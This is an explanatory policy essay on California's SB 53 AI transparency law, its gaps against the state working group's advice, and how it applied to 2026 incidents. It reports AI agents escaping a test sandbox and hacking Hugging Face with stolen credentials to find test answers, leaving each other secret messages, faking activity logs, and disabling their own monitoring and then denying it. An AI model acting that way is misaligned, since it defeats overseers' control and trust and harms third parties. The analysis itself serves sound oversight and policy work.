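The AI Alliance, a coalition that promotes open AI development, asked the working group in its *Feedback on the Draft Report by Joint California Policy Working Group* to explain why California needed new AI rules. It argued that existing laws already cover many uses of AI and that the risk depends on the use. For example, summarising a restaurant menu is safer than summarising a patient's symptoms. The working group partly agrees, since it suggests that agencies use their existing powers to deal with harms that incident reports reveal. But an agency can't apply an existing law to a problem it hasn't heard about. The AI Alliance also called the actual risk from downstream use the "biggest unknown", which is a good argument for collecting evidence about it.

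Casper and colleagues worry about the opposite mistake. They note that tobacco and fossil fuel interests repeatedly called for more evidence in order to delay regulation, and they list Newsom's veto message among recent calls for evidence-based AI policy. They distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how they do it. They argue that limited evidence can be a legitimate, though not necessarily decisive, reason to postpone a substantive rule, but that it is a reason to adopt process rules such as registration, documentation and incident reporting at once. They list 15 goals for process regulation and found that in February 2025 the United States had met only one, by setting up a national AI institute.

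Casper and colleagues published their paper before the California draft. Among other work, they criticised *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, a 2024 article by Bommasani, Li and 15 others. The article called for a "high evidentiary standard" before governments adopted highly committal policies. Casper and colleagues described its proposed milestones as "unworkably vague" and objected that five of the 17 authors had not disclosed ties to for-profit companies. Two of the five, Li and Percy Liang, later worked on the California report, which lists Stanford as their only affiliation.

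The California report addresses much of this criticism. Its main instruments are all process rules, several of which appear among the 15 goals, and it counts forecasts and simulations as evidence along with observed harm. *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, published in *Science* in 2025, has the same 17 authors as the earlier article, plus Chayes, Cuéllar and Singer. In a Stanford HAI interview about that work, Bommasani gave much the same warning about delay as Casper and colleagues had.

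Bommasani and colleagues recommend a "concrete plan of action" for using what companies disclose, but they don't write one or specify what test result or number of incidents should lead California to require a particular precaution. Without such a threshold, a company that dislikes a proposed rule can always ask for another year of data.

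## Did the law that followed narrow the gap?

SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, turned part of the working group's advice into law. Large developers now have to publish how they handle the most serious risks and report certain incidents to the state. But the legislature dropped independent audits from the bill, and state officials concluded that OpenAI didn't have to report a break-in by its models at another company in the summer of 2026.

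### What changed between the report and the law

AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), part of an online archive of AI legislation, reproduces the text of the law. SB 53 begins with findings, in which the legislature explains why it acted. Several follow the California report almost word for word, which makes the omissions easy to spot.

| Subject | California report | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies' internal research | "a significant information asymmetry can develop" | Finding (f): public trust "would significantly benefit from access to information" |
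| Key instruments of transparency | Whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public-facing information sharing | Finding (h): the same list without third-party evaluations |
| Benefits of transparency | Accountability, competition and public trust, "as part of a trust-but-verify approach" | Finding (g): the same three benefits, with no reference to verification |

The loss of the phrase "information asymmetry" matters little, because finding (l) describes the same problem in plainer words: some developers' reporting is not "consistent and sufficient", so the state has to make reporting mandatory. The loss of third-party evaluations matters more, because the legislature also cut them from the bill's requirements.

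### Who must tell what to whom

SB 53 applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties fall on large frontier developers, defined as those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Bommasani and colleagues had cautioned against thresholds based on a company's size, because small companies such as DeepSeek can build powerful models. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups quoted this warning when they asked the legislature for amendments.

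| What developers disclose | Which developers | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| A framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risk | Large | The public | Reviewed yearly, with material changes published within 30 days |
| A model's intended uses, restrictions and other basic facts | All frontier developers | The public | By the model's release |
| Summaries of risk assessments, their results and outside evaluators' involvement | Large | The public | By the model's release |
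| Summaries of risks from the company's internal use of its models | Large | California's Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company sets |
| Critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | The Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | Within 15 days |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

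The law sets a high threshold for "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaping its developer's or user's control, or committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

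SB 53 lets developers redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years. The vetoed SB 1047 would have let the attorney general ask for unredacted copies. SB 53 has no such clause, although the attorney general could presumably obtain those copies in an investigation.

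The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but only from large developers. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but SB 53 sets no civil penalty for failing to do so.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that a company could find a catastrophic risk in a model already in use and have no legal duty to reduce it. This is slightly too harsh, because a large developer must comply with its own framework and breaks the law if it fails to provide a safeguard promised there. But the company writes the promise itself and can weaken it later, as long as it publishes the new version with a justification.

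### What the legislature removed

An earlier version of SB 53 was closer to the working group's recommendations. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the changes shortly before the bill passed, and described them as a response to opponents' concerns. The most important for outsiders' access to information were:

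- **Audits.** Independent auditors would have checked compliance from 2030. The committee noted that this had matched the working group's emphasis on independent evaluation.
- **Internal use.** Companies would have published their assessments of the risks from models they use internally. Now they send summaries to the state, and the public can't request them.
- **Contractors.** Outside testers and auditors lost whistleblower protection.
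- **Incidents without harm.** Some kinds of incident became reportable only if they hurt someone.

The legislature also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

Some of these cuts were compatible with the working group's advice. Bommasani and colleagues had recommended a narrow definition of incidents at first, and had left open whether whistleblower laws should cover contractors, because covering them would cost companies more. Cutting the audits was different, because they were the bill's main way of checking what companies say.

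Even among employees, the special whistleblower protection covers only those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Tracy Rosenberg of the advocacy group Oakland Privacy, which had supported an early draft, told the San Francisco Public Press that she found the final text disappointing. Other employees still have California's general protection for reporting a violation of the law. SB 53 makes that protection more useful by making it illegal for a large developer to break its own safety framework, which addresses a gap the working group had pointed out.

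### Training data and downstream impact

The working group wanted more disclosure in five areas. SB 53 covers three of them, safety practices, security and testing before release, but only for catastrophic risks. It requires little disclosure on the other two, training data and downstream impact, on which developers had scored poorly in the 2024 transparency index. A developer has to publish a model's intended uses but doesn't have to disclose how people actually use it or where its training data came from.

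California left training data disclosure to AB 2013, which xAI is challenging in court. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) doubts that the penalties are high enough. The state would probably enforce AB 2013 through its unfair competition law, which allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. A company could rationally choose to break the disclosure law, because disclosing its sources may expose it to a much more expensive copyright or privacy case. California has no comparable law for downstream impact, and SB 53's incident reports will capture only the worst harms.

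### The first year

Much of what SB 53 requires was already normal practice among the leading companies. Anthropic supported the bill and told the committee that it would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". The law may therefore have produced less new information than its list of duties suggests. Its main benefit could be to keep companies from withdrawing information they already share, which has some value given how quickly they stopped cooperating with the transparency index.

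SB 53 hasn't stopped AI companies from promising less. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development as they approached certain red lines, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. SB 53 allows this if the company publishes the change and explains it. But a large developer now breaks the law if it makes a material change without publishing a justification. *Silent Revision* (2026) sets out to measure quiet changes.

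Publishing the frameworks also lets outsiders compare a company's conduct with its promises. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) argues that public assessments can push companies to improve, particularly if their reputation affects recruitment or relations with regulators. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made such a comparison and accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex.

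OpenAI had rated the model a high cybersecurity risk. Its framework called for special safeguards for such models against behaviour such as deception and sabotage of safety research. The Midas Project said that OpenAI appeared to have released the model without them. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It said it had tried to clarify the wording in the safety report it released with the model.

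The Midas Project could make the accusation only because both documents were public, which counts in favour of disclosure. But if a company can decide what an ambiguous passage in its framework means on the day it releases a model, the duty to follow the framework is weak. A court might not accept OpenAI's reading, and the ban on misleading statements might also apply, but only the attorney general can bring a case.

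Officials don't seem to know how well the law is working. At a hearing on 10 August 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", as Mission Local reported. Incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from California's public records law, so outsiders can't check whether companies are sending them. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce annual reports on the incidents it has reviewed, but these will combine the incidents and leave out the companies' names.

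### Testing the law on the Hugging Face hack

SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or theft or alteration of them, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to get round its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

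The deception clause excludes tests designed to provoke that behaviour.

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could hack, and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from doing so. The models were supposed to stay in an isolated environment, but they reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in the only service connecting that environment to the outside. They then broke into Hugging Face with stolen credentials, apparently to find the answers to their test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own testing.

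Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told the August hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. He was clearly right on three of the four definitions, because nobody was hurt and the damage appears to have been far below $1 billion.

The deception clause is harder to dismiss. The law excludes evaluations designed to make a model deceive its developer. OpenAI's evaluation tested hacking, so the wording does not cover it, although KQED reported that it was excluded. Mission Local reported that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, which looks a lot like deceiving the developer. The state would still have to decide whether the deception showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, and reasonable people could disagree about that.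 But METR's findings came out in late August, after Snow had spoken, so the office may have reached its view without them.

Even METR and its partner Redwood Research saw only part of what happened. OpenAI limited their inquiry to 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, although it had detected irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how well the company responded. Attorney General Rob Bonta has since announced his own investigation, which doesn't depend on OpenAI's permission in the same way.

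OpenAI reported the hack to the European Commission's AI Office, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. California, where OpenAI is based, had not required the company to report it.

### Two more incidents and a redacted assessment

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor, so the breach almost certainly falls short of SB 53's thresholds for death, injury and damage. OpenAI didn't have to tell California unless the agent also deceived the company in a dangerous way. A report to California might not have helped Australia, because SB 53 lets officials pass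 reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but doesn't mention foreign governments or the victims of a breach.

OpenAI's disclosure of 20 October fits the law better. The company described two cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, and one of them then falsely denied it, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). This apparently happened outside any test designed to provoke such behaviour. But the agent may not have used deception to get round the monitoring, since the false denial came afterwards, and OpenAI said the behaviour could be "benign" over-persistence. Whether the case was reportable again depends on whether it showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI makes that judgement first, and if it decides the case did not, the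 state may never hear of the incident.

The working group wanted reporting to make the government less dependent on what companies choose to say. In these cases, the law left that dependence mostly unchanged. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Trust but Verify* that California still needs to make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents. Singer and his co-author Cuéllar both worked on the California report, and Cuéllar has since joined Anthropic.

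Outside evaluators can learn more, but the public may still see little of what they find. In November 2026, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Using internal data that Anthropic let it access, METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR also concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration, which makes the assessment a good example of outside verification correcting a company's account.

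However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers speed up. That may be a sound reason, but other researchers can't check the redacted evidence, so readers have to trust METR's judgement much as they previously had to trust Anthropic's. They are still better off, since METR has less reason to play the finding down.

### From disclosure to auditing

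The incidents changed some minds about SB 53, including at OpenAI, which had lobbied against the bill in 2025. In August 2026 the company asked California to strengthen the law and require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Such incidents would include conduct that could get past another company's security controls, as happened at Hugging Face. An expert told Fortune (2026) that the proposal might also protect OpenAI's lead by creating an obstacle for competitors. That is possible, but the proposal would still close a gap in the law.

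Newsom acted too, ordering state agencies in September to develop new safety plans that revived parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). On 18 November his office announced the next steps towards "mandatory safety standards and oversight" (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

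Other states have borrowed from SB 53 and gone further. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives large developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). This deadline is shorter than SB 53's, but it helps only when the law requires the incident to be reported.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state laws up to June 2026, found that modest bills mirroring industry practice had passed while the strictest ones had failed. In July, Illinois enacted SB 315, the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, as Morrison Foerster reported in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028, two years earlier than the ones California removed from SB 53 would have.

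The federal government has asked for auditors sooner, but only through voluntary commitments. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 under a White House accord, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before they know which standards to check against. The auditors will also have contracts with the companies they audit, so they don't meet the working group's definition of a third party.
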